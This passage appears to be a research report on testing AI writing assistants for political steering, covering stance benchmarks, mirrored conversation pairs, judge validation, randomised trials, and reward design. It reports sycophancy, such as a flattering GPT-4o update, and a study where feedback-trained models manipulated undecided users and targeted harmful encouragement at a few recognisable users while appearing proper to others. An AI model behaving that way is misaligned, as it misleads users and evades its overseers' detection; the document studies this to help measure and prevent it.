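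Models usually followed an instruction to take a side, but they often hedged. GPT-4o mini typically included some opposing material on 77 of the 212 issues when prompted for a positive text, and on 86 when prompted for a negative one. This would be a mild form of flattening in a letter for a user who had chosen a side. The more positive the model was about an issue by default, the less often it wrote a wholly negative text on request.

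The models had very similar defaults. On the 20 issues for which the researchers had data on US voters, all of the models were closer overall to Democrats than to Republicans. An assistant from another developer would have been a poor check on these models because it would probably have shared their slant.

These models are now old, but Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues adapted the method for the Swedish election of September 2026 in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026). They tested six models in Swedish on 107 policy proposals, using 77 of the templates. OpenAI's model usually wrote balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok 4.3 usually wrote text entirely in favour on 50, and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 38. Grok also leaned the opposite way from the other models on several issues. On introducing a third legal gender, for example, it averaged −0.46 on a scale from −2 to 2, while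 the others averaged +0.83.

All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences in distance between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. No model usually opposed any of the 107 proposals, which may reflect the prompts more than the models. The English example of a "neutral" prompt is a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already calls for an argument on one side. Bruinsma and colleagues acknowledge that the wording and choice of proposals could explain this result.

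*Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, August 2026) compared templated prompts with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote using real ones as examples. The same model appeared to have different stances depending on which kind of prompt it received, most visibly when the prompts were meant to be neutral. The templates overstated the model's leaning in the direction suggested by the words inserted into the template's slot.

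Templates can also produce positions that hardly anybody holds, such as "climate change is good". Three people ranked the templated prompts as less realistic than the other two kinds, which they rated about equally. Three models also ranked the templated prompts lowest, and agreed with each other more than the people did. A model might behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, although Chalkidis didn't show that this happened. His study covered only six topics, but it gives good reason to distrust a stance score based on one style of prompt.

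A tester could send the apartment-block message to an assistant 200 times and sort the drafts by complaint. This would show whether the assistant tends to choose one framing, which stance scores miss. If 180 drafts were about procedure, the assistant would be choosing that framing for most users who send a similar message.

### Mirrored pairs

Most of these tests examine a single reply, but an assistant can also steer through its questions and summaries. A *mirrored pair* is two test conversations that are alike in everything except which side the user leans to. The apartment-block message could have this partner:

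> Something about the campaign against the new block by the school feels wrong. I'm not against the neighbours. It's like nobody asked us.

Suppose each simulated user goes on to make six points, four for the side they lean to and two for the other. A tester could then compare the questions the assistant asks, the share of each side's points it reflects, and the labels it supplies. These results are invented:

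| | User leans against the block | User leans toward the block |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asking the user to justify a point | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Points against the block reflected | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Points for the block reflected | 0 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Label supplied | "overdevelopment" | "some support for new homes" |

The first conversation alone might suggest amplification, since the assistant reflected most of the user's own side and none of the other. The second looks more like flattening. Together they show a directional bias, because the assistant reflected five of the six points against the block and only two of the six in its favour. It also questioned the supporter more closely and gave them a weaker label. The problem would be flattening if the assistant had neglected each user's own side in both conversations, or amplification if it had neglected the opposite side in both.

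One pair proves little, because the assistant may have reflected those points by chance. Suppose a tester runs 20 pairs and counts how many favour each side. An assistant with no lean would produce a split of 15 to 5 or more extreme about 4% of the time, so that result would be reasonable evidence of a lean. The pairs should cover many issues, since an assistant may lean one way on housing and another on policing.

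The tester also has to decide what the simulated users say after the first message. Fixed replies keep the conversations comparable but may not answer the assistant's questions. A model playing the user can respond naturally, but its own habits may affect the result. It makes sense to use fixed replies to count the points the assistant reflects back, and a model to see how small choices build up.

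Political views are also hard to mirror. The arguments for the block differ from the arguments against it, and one side may have better evidence. An assistant isn't biased if it challenges one user's false claim but not the other user's true one. People from both sides should therefore check that the two users are equally reasonable and sure of themselves. Chalkidis offers a useful starting point. He told the model writing his prompts to match the two sides in intensity and to convey a stance through assumptions and selected facts as well as loaded words.

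### Which parts are published methods

The full comparison of questions, reflections and labels is a proposal, but parts of it exist. Anthropic uses a method called Paired Prompts to check whether a model responds differently to requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. It compares the replies, not how a longer conversation develops.

In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) studied gender bias in text that people wrote with an assistant. They gave 123 students a short biography and asked for a career plan. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in the subject's name and pronouns. A classifier measured the share of sentences describing the subject as independent or ambitious. The table shows how much higher this share was for male subjects.

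| Help the student had | Gap between male and female subjects |
|---|---|
| None | 0.117 |
| Assistant with a neutral prompt | 0.032 |
| Assistant told to follow gender stereotypes | 0.242 |

Any paired test needs a baseline like the first row, which shows the gap that arises without an assistant. A tester who saw only the last row would attribute the whole gap to the assistant. The gap was larger in essays written with the biased assistant because descriptions of women were weaker, while descriptions of men stayed about the same. Political tests should likewise report results for each side separately.

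Some tests already use longer conversations. Vetto, a company that tests models, runs 54 scenarios with simulated users spread evenly across social and economic positions. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 multi-stage role-play scenarios. At its peak, the role-play led models to express about 0.75 more values strongly, out of ten, than direct political questions did. The answers also became more sensitive to rewording in later stages. Longer conversations may therefore reveal more about a model, but they need more repetitions.

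CivicEval, the test that the CivicChats team built for its voting chatbot, comes closest to scoring the conversation itself. According to *CivicChats*, a separate model reads whole conversations and applies checklists for even-handedness, suitable challenge, and leading or manipulative language. The checklists could catch a question such as "What worries you most about the extra traffic?", which a stance score would miss. But the team doesn't describe comparing mirrored users, which could show that the chatbot asks a seemingly fair question of only one side. The team also gives no scores.

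*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that support a user's control over their own life, including asking clarifying questions. The average score for that behaviour was 24%, though several of the newest models at the time scored between 62% and 81%. A model lost points for not asking about the most important missing information. The published description doesn't mention a penalty for leading questions, so a question like "Are you worried about traffic?" might score well.

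Models averaged 42% on avoiding value manipulation. Anthropic's models scored lowest, at 25%, even though they did best overall across the six behaviours. The test deliberately avoided political values. Its simulated users cared about odd things, such as palindromes, and had to give up something for them, such as money. A model that discourages someone from choosing a job because its name is a palindrome wouldn't necessarily discourage their view on housing. Each test was also a single message, so it couldn't detect selective reflection. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to use the scores as training targets.

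### The developers' own results

OpenAI's political bias test, introduced in 2025, has about 500 prompts covering 100 topics, each from several political angles, some of them emotionally charged. Its principle, quoted by MediaPost, is that a slanted prompt can change how a model sounds but shouldn't change its arguments, its facts or how fully it covers each side. OpenAI found that strongly charged liberal prompts made models less objective than any other prompts did.

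OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes nonpolitical responses, such as recipes and computer code. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. As The Decoder notes, the company used its own definitions of bias and developed the test mainly for English and the United States. The test also measures bias in what the assistant says in its own voice, so it doesn't show whether a letter written for a user keeps the user's stance.

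Anthropic has reported political bias results for its models since February 2025. In late 2025 it published a test with 1,350 paired prompts. On it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5 and Llama 4, and about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, according to AINews' *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude's Political Even-Handedness*. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 describes the model as similar to earlier ones on bias and integrity. These results don't cover the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

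According to Axios, the public probably perceives more bias than developers' test results show. People in the first co-writing experiment noticed a slant less often when the assistant agreed with them, so user ratings are most informative when a tester reports each side's ratings separately, as in Stray's approval test. User ratings also can't replace comparing the output with the user's original words, because a reader may find a letter fair without knowing what its writer wanted to say.

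### Checking the judges

Nearly all of these tests use a language model to score the text. If the judge has the same slant as the model it is scoring, it may rate a slanted answer as balanced. The Swedish study used Gemini 2.5 Flash as its judge, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the models tested. The researchers have prepared 540 answers for two people to score independently but haven't finished that check, so the results are still provisional.

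The most obvious way to check a model judge is to compare its scores with human ones. For IssueBench, Röttger and colleagues labelled 500 answers by hand and compared 13 models as judges. The best one almost never confused support with opposition. Most of its mistakes were between "only" and "mostly" supporting, or "only" and "mostly" opposing. That is good enough for finding directional bias, but it is a problem for detecting flattening and amplification, which requires telling a firm text from a hedged one.

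Human scores aren't perfect either. When 468 people scored 900 answers for HumanAgencyBench, their agreement was weak, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The main AI judge agreed better with the average human score, at 0.58. This supports using the judge, but an average can hide a political split. For political text, the tester should recruit people from each side and check whether the judge agrees with one group more than the other.

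A second judge from another developer also helps. Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade 250 of its prompts, and the largest disagreement was over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The two judges applied different standards of fairness, which an overall agreement figure could have hidden. However, agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it looks, because models from different developers often have similar political leanings.

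A tester can check whether the judge leans to one side by giving it mirrored texts. Suppose people on both sides agree that two letters about the block, one for it and one against, are equally strong. A fair judge should give them scores that add up to 1, such as 0.7 and 0.3. If it gives 0.75 and 0.35, it is scoring both letters 0.05 too high. This error would distort a test of default stance, but it would cancel out in y − x if it affected the original and edited texts equally. It wouldn't cancel if the judge scored polished writing as more favourable, because that would raise only the edited text's score. The tester could detect this problem by adding letters that people have polished without changing the meaning.

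The tester can also give the judge less to decide. Asking which of ten points appear in a summary takes little political judgement compared with asking whether the summary is fair, and a person can check the answer in a minute. For mirrored pairs, the judge could list the points and labels in each conversation without knowing the purpose of the test, and the tester could then compare the lists using simple arithmetic. Judging whether a question is leading will still take some interpretation, so that part of the test needs the most human checking.

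## Measuring the effect on people

An assistant could pass every test of its writing and still change what its users think. Scientific American reported that in the biased autocomplete experiments, views shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text. Checking their essays for the assistant's words would not have revealed this shift.

The same could happen to the apartment-block user. Suppose the assistant asks "Is it the traffic?", and the user starts noticing the lorries and later writes a letter only about them. A provenance record would attribute every phrase to the user. Checking the letter against the conversation wouldn't reveal the question's influence either, because the user did talk about lorries, though only after the question. A randomised trial can show whether different questions lead, on average, to different letters.

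Text can mislead in the other direction too, since people sometimes sign arguments they don't believe. So a trial has to measure people's views separately from their drafts.

### Choosing the comparison

| Compare the assistant with | A difference would show | It could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Writing alone | That using the assistant changes views | Whether the cause was steering or more careful thought |
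| A scribe that adds nothing | That the assistant's questions, facts or wordings change views | Whether those contributions helped or steered |
| The same assistant with the opposite hidden leaning | That the result depends on the helper's leaning | Anything both assistants do alike |

A control group that writes alone is the easiest to run but the hardest to interpret. A user who realises during the conversation that they would have wanted a building with two storeys fewer will express a different view from someone who wrote alone, even though the assistant helped as it should. Persuasion researchers often have the control group chat with a model about something else. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a non-political topic. This rules out the effect of merely using a chatbot, but still can't separate steering from reflection.

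A scribe writes down what the user says, asks "anything else?" and reads it back. This gives the user the same chance to talk the problem through as the assistant does, so any remaining difference comes from what the assistant contributed. A human scribe may reveal an opinion by nodding, which some of the Yale moderators were allowed to do, so a program with a few fixed prompts is easier to keep neutral.

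The opposite-leanings comparison tests whether the helper's leaning affects users' final views. The two groups get the same kind of help and differ only in which way the helper leans, so if their final views differ by more than chance would explain, the leaning influenced them. Researchers don't have to decide what each user's true view was, or how much a good conversation should have changed it.

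Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, ran a trial of this kind with 299 Democrats and Republicans. Each person used a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without knowing which. They reported their opinions on two obscure topics, such as covenant marriage or multifamily housing, before and after asking the model about them. They also divided a city's spare funds among four services before and after getting the model's feedback.

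The bias influenced even people with opposing political views. Democrats who used the conservative version moved an average of 5.7% of the budget away from education, and Republicans who used the liberal version moved 6.6% away from public safety. Noticing the bias didn't reduce its effect.

A trial needs both a liberal and a conservative version, as the results for the neutral version show. On topics that liberals usually support, the neutral version moved people of both parties in a liberal direction, and the liberal version moved them no further. A trial that compared only those two would have found no effect. The neutral version had also declined to take a stance on 76% of the statements in a political questionnaire, so it would have done well on a test of stated opinions. It may not have steered anyone, though. Most participants began by asking what the topic was, and they may simply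 have liked what they learned.

Fisher and colleagues told their models to be biased, so their trial measures how much a slanted assistant can change people's views. To test the procedure for helping without steering, a developer should keep the trial's design but instruct both versions of the assistant to help the user without steering. Each version should also get an opposing private opinion, such as "you believe the town badly needs homes" or "you believe the town is overbuilt". If the two groups of users still end up with different views, the instructions didn't stop the assistant's opinions from influencing them. This would be a stress test, and an assistant with no assigned opinion would probably have a smaller effect.

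Adding a scribe group can reveal habits that both versions of the assistant share. If both assisted groups write about procedure 70% of the time and the scribe group does so 40% of the time, the assistant is changing people's complaints regardless of the assistant's leaning.

### What to measure beforehand

Asking for people's views at the start makes a trial much more precise, because researchers can then measure how far each person's views changed. But people may stick to an answer they have already given, so Jakesch and colleagues asked only at the end.

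Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested how serious this problem is. They repeated six political science experiments with 13,163 US adults and randomly chose who would answer the main question beforehand. Asking it beforehand made the effects slightly smaller, but they concluded that the extra precision was usually worth it. They cite an earlier estimate that detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 1,000 people without a baseline and 200 to 600 with one.

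Adjusting for people's baseline answers reduces the number of people a trial needs, and the reduction is larger when their first and second answers agree more closely. If the correlation between the two answers is r, the trial needs about 1 − r² times as many people as it would without the adjustment. That is 51% as many with a correlation of 0.7 and 91% as many with a correlation of 0.3. People with unformed views probably give less stable answers than most, so the adjustment may help less in a trial of articulation than in ordinary survey research.

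The baseline question can also influence how people articulate their views. A person asked to rate the apartment block from 1 to 5 learns that the researchers see it as something to be for or against. An open question is less likely to have this effect. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants chose an issue that mattered to them and described their position in at least 100 characters before talking to a chatbot. A trial of articulation could ask for a rough sentence instead, and leave out the baseline for a random half of participants to see whether answering it affected the results.

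### What to measure afterwards

A stance rating would miss a change in what people object to, so the trial should also include questions about what bothers them most and what would satisfy them. People should answer without the draft in front of them, so that they don't just copy from it. Raters who don't know which assistant each person used could then read the answers and guess which way that assistant leaned. If they guess better than chance, the assistant's leaning shows in what people say they want.

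Researchers should also record what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In a second study, giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing their attitudes but the least effective for getting them to sign a petition. An assistant could therefore affect whether a resident sends the letter without changing the resident's opinion of the block.

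Effects measured at the end of a session may not last. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuasion shifted attitudes by 12.9 points at first but by only 1.9 after a median of ten months. However, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's effect on moral judgments persisted after two weeks. That study is much weaker evidence because it had only about 50 participants and the two-week result was barely significant after the researchers removed two outliers.

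It would make sense to follow up with people after two weeks and again after several months. Each time, the researchers could ask for the person's view, then show them their statement and ask whether they would still sign it. The second question measures later endorsement, but asking it first would remind people of the wording. The researchers should also compare how many people drop out of each group. If those who felt pushed don't come back, the results will make the assistant look better than it was.

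Most trials involve a single conversation, but real users come back. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset from a study that randomly assigned people to one of four models and had them discuss the same topic with it for four weeks. An opposite-leanings trial could use the same schedule to test whether small shifts add up.

### Consent and debriefing

A trial that hides a model's leanings from participants deceives them about something that may affect their political views. Fisher and colleagues told participants only that they would be using AI language models. At the end, the researchers explained the possible bias and let participants withdraw, but nobody did.

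Researchers could be more open than this. The consent form could say that some assistants favor one side and that participants will find out later which one they had, much as patients in a drug trial know they may get a placebo. This might make people more cautious and so reduce the effect, but warnings made no difference in the autocomplete experiments, so the trial would probably still work.

In the same experiments, telling people afterwards that the assistant was biased didn't undo the shift in their views, so a general explanation may not be enough as a debriefing. The researchers could also show each person what an assistant with the opposite bias would have asked and written, and let them revise their statement. Nobody has tested whether this works, so the trial should measure views again after the debriefing.

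Delayed follow-up makes the problem worse. If researchers debrief people on the first day, the follow-up no longer measures the assistant's effect alone. If they wait, people may spend months with a view that an experiment gave them. Waiting two weeks seems defensible on an issue with no vote or hearing coming up. For longer follow-ups, it would be better to debrief people first and accept that the study may underestimate the effect.

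### How many people a trial needs

For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / shift²

Here SD is the standard deviation of people's answers, and the shift is the smallest difference in average views that the trial should detect. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm one time in 20 if there is no difference. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a shift of the chosen size. With a standard deviation of 1 on a five-point scale, the formula simplifies to about 15.7 / shift².

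| Shift on a five-point scale | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 393 |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 |
| 0.05 | about 6,280 |
| 0.01 | about 157,000 |

Detecting a shift one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many people. A trial with 63 people per group is large enough to detect a shift of half a point, but it would detect a shift of 0.1 only about 9% of the time. When it did, it would exaggerate the shift, because a difference has to be about 0.35 to count as significant in a trial this small. If a developer ran such a trial and reported "no significant effect", that would be very little evidence against a shift of 0.1.

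A shift of 0.1 standard deviations is too small for any user to notice. But suppose a million people use the assistant, and their opinions follow a bell curve centred on the middle of the scale. Moving everyone by 0.1 in the same direction would carry about 4% of them, or 40,000 people, across the midpoint, turning an even split into 54 to 46. Effects that matter for an election or a planning policy can therefore be far too small for most laboratory studies to detect.

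Comparing two assistants with opposite leanings makes small effects easier to find. If each assistant moves people by 0.1, the groups end up 0.2 apart, and the trial needs 393 people per group rather than 1,570. The developer would have to remember that this gap is twice the effect of either assistant.

Showing that an assistant doesn't steer takes slightly more people than finding that it does. The developer has to say how large a shift would matter, then show that the true difference is very likely smaller. If the assistant causes no shift at all, a trial needs about 1,710 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a shift of 0.1 in either direction. No realistic trial could rule out a shift of 0.01. The trial should also cover many issues, because a trial in which 3,000 people all discuss the same apartment block can't show what happens when people discuss policing.

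### DeliberationBench

A trial can show that an assistant changes people's views without showing whether the change was good. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose comparing the change with the results of deliberative polls, which record people's opinions before and after a moderated discussion. If talking to a model moves opinions in the same direction as a poll did, they count this as initial evidence that the influence is legitimate. People can accept this test without agreeing on which opinions are correct, as long as they agree that deliberation is a fair way to change them.

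The benchmark uses four American polls from 2019 to 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. The polls cover 65 proposals on 12 topics. Half the topics concern how AI chatbots should behave, and the others include taxes, benefits, voting and energy.

Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 US adults and assigned each one a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed the topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The researchers' only instruction to the models was not to reveal their names, so as to measure default behaviour. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. A suggested opening message asked the model to be a "discussion partner" and help them explore their own views, which is fairly close to asking for help articulating them.

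Conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of people who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. The main analysis compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original poll. The two were positively related for both the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01) and the others (p = 0.02). The relationship was not significant among people who had talked about travel, so using a chatbot probably doesn't by itself explain the result.

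The models differed from the polls in their effect on disagreement:

| US policy proposals | Deliberative polls | Talking to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the spread of opinions (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Change in the gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which would be a form of amplification. They didn't test this, and the increase in spread was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07).

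They also found no significant differences in how the six models changed people's views, although participants rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than the others. The lack of significant differences is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model if the sample was divided evenly. By the formula above, a simple comparison of two models on one proposal would reliably detect a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, or somewhat less with the baseline, but could easily miss smaller ones.

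Hewitt and colleagues warn developers not to use the benchmark as a training target. A model could reach the same result as a poll by different means. *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* (Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt) gives the examples of faulty arguments and presenting only one side. A model could also improve on a poll by giving people better information, and training it to match the poll would penalise this. Hewitt and colleagues therefore don't consider a perfect correlation ideal, though a zero or negative one would concern them.

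They hope developers will eventually report results for each new model. Since human trials are expensive, they plan to simulate users and run a trial only when the simulation gives an unusual result. This could save a lot of money, but a simulation might miss a new kind of influence, and that is the case where a human trial would be most useful.

### Are deliberative polls a fair standard?

The case for the premise is that deliberative polls have safeguards that a chatbot conversation lacks. Participants hear from people who disagree with them, competing experts answer their questions, and no single speaker controls the discussion. Participants also often learn something. If a model moved people in the opposite direction from these polls on most issues, it would be reasonable to ask why.

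But the help that poll participants receive could also influence their views. Somebody chooses the briefing materials, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, and the Yale experiment showed how much a moderator can affect a vote. The benchmark also assumes that a different random sample of people would have changed their minds in much the same way. Researchers could check this by randomly splitting each poll's discussion groups in half and comparing the results. If the halves often disagreed, a model's failure to match the poll would mean little.

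The standard also goes out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll, and 2023 opinions about chatbots may not reflect current ones. All the data come from the United States, and the researchers acknowledge that other traditions may define desirable influence differently.

The most serious problem for articulation is that the benchmark uses averages. Suppose a poll on the apartment block raised average support from 5.0 to 5.6, with some residents becoming more supportive after learning about the school's finances and others less supportive because they worried more about traffic. An assistant that pushed every resident up by 0.6 would match the poll exactly, but it would have ignored the reasons of residents whose support should have fallen.

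An assistant that helped people state their views without moving them in any common direction would score badly on DeliberationBench. The average changes in its users' views would be close to zero and mostly random, so they would correlate little with the changes in the poll. The benchmark counts a low correlation as a warning sign, but it might be the best result for someone who only wanted help with a letter. DeliberationBench is therefore a reasonable way to flag possible problems in models that discuss public issues, but it doesn't measure whether they help people say what they think.

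### What deployed conversations can show

Trials are artificial, but developers already have millions of real conversations they can study. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by an Anthropic researcher, analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would leave the user with false beliefs, value judgments that weren't really theirs, or actions that didn't fit their values. In one example, a person who values a forest but is short of time asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment doesn't reflect their position, their action doesn't fit their values.

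A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Software grouped summaries of similar conversations so that the researchers didn't have to read private messages. More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's. With so few levels, that is a loose standard, since rating a "mild" conversation "moderate" would count as agreement.

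| | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgments | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none found |
| Distorted actions | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

The top figure is about one conversation in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 like this daily. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about society and culture, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

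They also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Ratings were above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential, and for those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average only where there were signs that users' value judgments or actions had been distorted. Those signs often included regret, as when users sent a message the AI had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". People who choose to rate a conversation may not be typical, but this is further evidence that approval is a poor test for steering.

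The ratings for value judgments mostly depend on whether the *user* hands the decision over, for example by asking whether they are a good person, so the rates don't estimate how often Claude steers people. If the assistant asked three questions about traffic and then wrote a letter about traffic, the conversation would probably count as "none", because the user kept making the decisions.

Logs also lack most of what a trial would measure. They don't contain the user's view from before the conversation, or what the user would have said to a different assistant. Sharma and colleagues could see only one conversation at a time, so they would miss a user who regretted a letter but never mentioned it to Claude. They think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound, and they call for interviews and randomised trials.

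Developers could still learn more from logs than they do now. Because models' replies vary randomly, two users who send nearly the same vague message may get different first questions. If their letters usually end up being about whatever the first question raised, such as traffic or the consultation, that question is probably influencing the complaint. This would be close to a natural experiment, although it would show only what people wrote.

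To find out what users believe, a developer could ask them for permission to vary the assistant's questions and to contact them two weeks later. If one in 300 agreed, a million users would yield about 3,300 participants, enough to detect a shift of 0.1. Volunteers may be more interested in politics or more trusting of the developer than other users, so the result might not hold for everyone.

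## Training an assistant to help without steering

A developer who finds steering in tests may not be able to fix it with instructions alone. When Röttger and colleagues instructed models to preserve a writer's stance, the drafts still made people sound more extreme. The developer can instead change what the model learns to write during training.

Much of this training is *reinforcement learning*. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system gives each one a rating, called the *reward*, and training makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several rewards that the company combines, such as those for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight on each reward shapes the final model. The usual training objective, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out formally,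 also limits how far the model can move from a fixed starting version. If residents give better ratings to letters that end with a demand, the model will write more demands, even if it has no political aim.

### Why immediate approval is a poor reward

Developers like to use approval as a reward because users provide it without being paid, for instance by clicking a thumbs-up button. But users often approve drafts that misstate their views, so rewarding approval also rewards the misstatements they don't notice. Rewarding approval can also teach an assistant *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them when independent judgment would be more useful.

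On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. To correct this, OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The GPT-4o update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't report retraining the model without the new reward to confirm this. In its first statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

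Approval can mislead a developer twice if it is both the reward in training and the test before release, because a model that has learned to please people will pass that test. The small group of users who tried OpenAI's update before release seemed to like it. The automated tests also looked good, but none of those that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

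Research on people's preferences mostly supports this concern. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Sharma and others, which found that five assistants were sycophantic and that human raters tended to prefer answers that matched a user's views over accurate ones. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people talk to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. People who got the sycophantic version became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality.

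In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions about how much to agree. The table shows how three of the versions did on standard tests.

| Instructions | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accuracy when a user kept challenging the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Agree and validate | 89.5% | 8.7% |

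About 200 people then talked with one of the versions about policies such as a four-day working week, and another 198 used one to get feedback on emails they had written. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used, so people's approval of a version didn't match the quality of their emails.

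However, Naveed and Fain's participants didn't like the most agreeable version any better than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that extra sycophancy made a chatbot seem less useful and less enjoyable. These studies suggest that people like roughly the amount of agreement that current models already give them. Rewarding approval may therefore not produce endless flattery, but it would work against a developer's attempts to make the model less agreeable. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* found that Democrats and Republicans both liked neutral answers most, though they preferred answers from their own side to those from the other. That is encouraging for answers in the assistant's own voice, but it doesn't show which version of their own letter people would choose.

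Conlon and Schwardmann also found that sycophantic text doesn't always make people more extreme. Their 1,500 participants said which way they leaned on tasks such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger, and some then consulted a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, but still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the advice outweighed the flattery, and people became more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

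This is encouraging for investment decisions, but less clearly so for helping people articulate their views. A chatbot might warmly agree with a resident who still leaves with a milder complaint than they came with. Training the chatbot not to flatter wouldn't necessarily keep it from softening the complaint.

Approval is also a weak guide when a user's first guess about their own concern is wrong. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. An ordinary chatbot behaved much like one told to provide examples that confirmed the user's guess. Only 5.9% of its users found the rule, compared with 29.5% of people who saw random examples that fitted the rule. If the apartment-block user guesses that the problem is traffic, an agreeable assistant could keep supplying reasons to worry about traffic, and the user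 would probably be pleased with the help.

### What models learn from users' reactions

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When users asked political questions, the model learned to infer their opinions and agree strongly, however extreme those opinions were.

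Another of their tests is closer to helping someone with a half-formed view. The simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup was unrealistic, because users who made the harmful choice then had a good experience and rated the model more highly. But without being told to persuade anyone, the model learned to move undecided users toward whichever choice led to better ratings.

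The model could also learn to treat some users differently from others. Williams and colleagues set up therapy-like conversations in which only 2% of users rated harmful encouragement highly. The model learned to recognise these users from hints in their background and gave them harmful encouragement, while behaving properly with everyone else, so an average over all users would barely show the problem.

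*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern when the model couldn't tell users apart. The study used an existing training system in which a simulated user's emotional reaction is the reward. In the system's standard pool, 24.6% of simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with this share set between 0 and 50%. They then showed it 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts where the community had already decided whether the writer was at fault.

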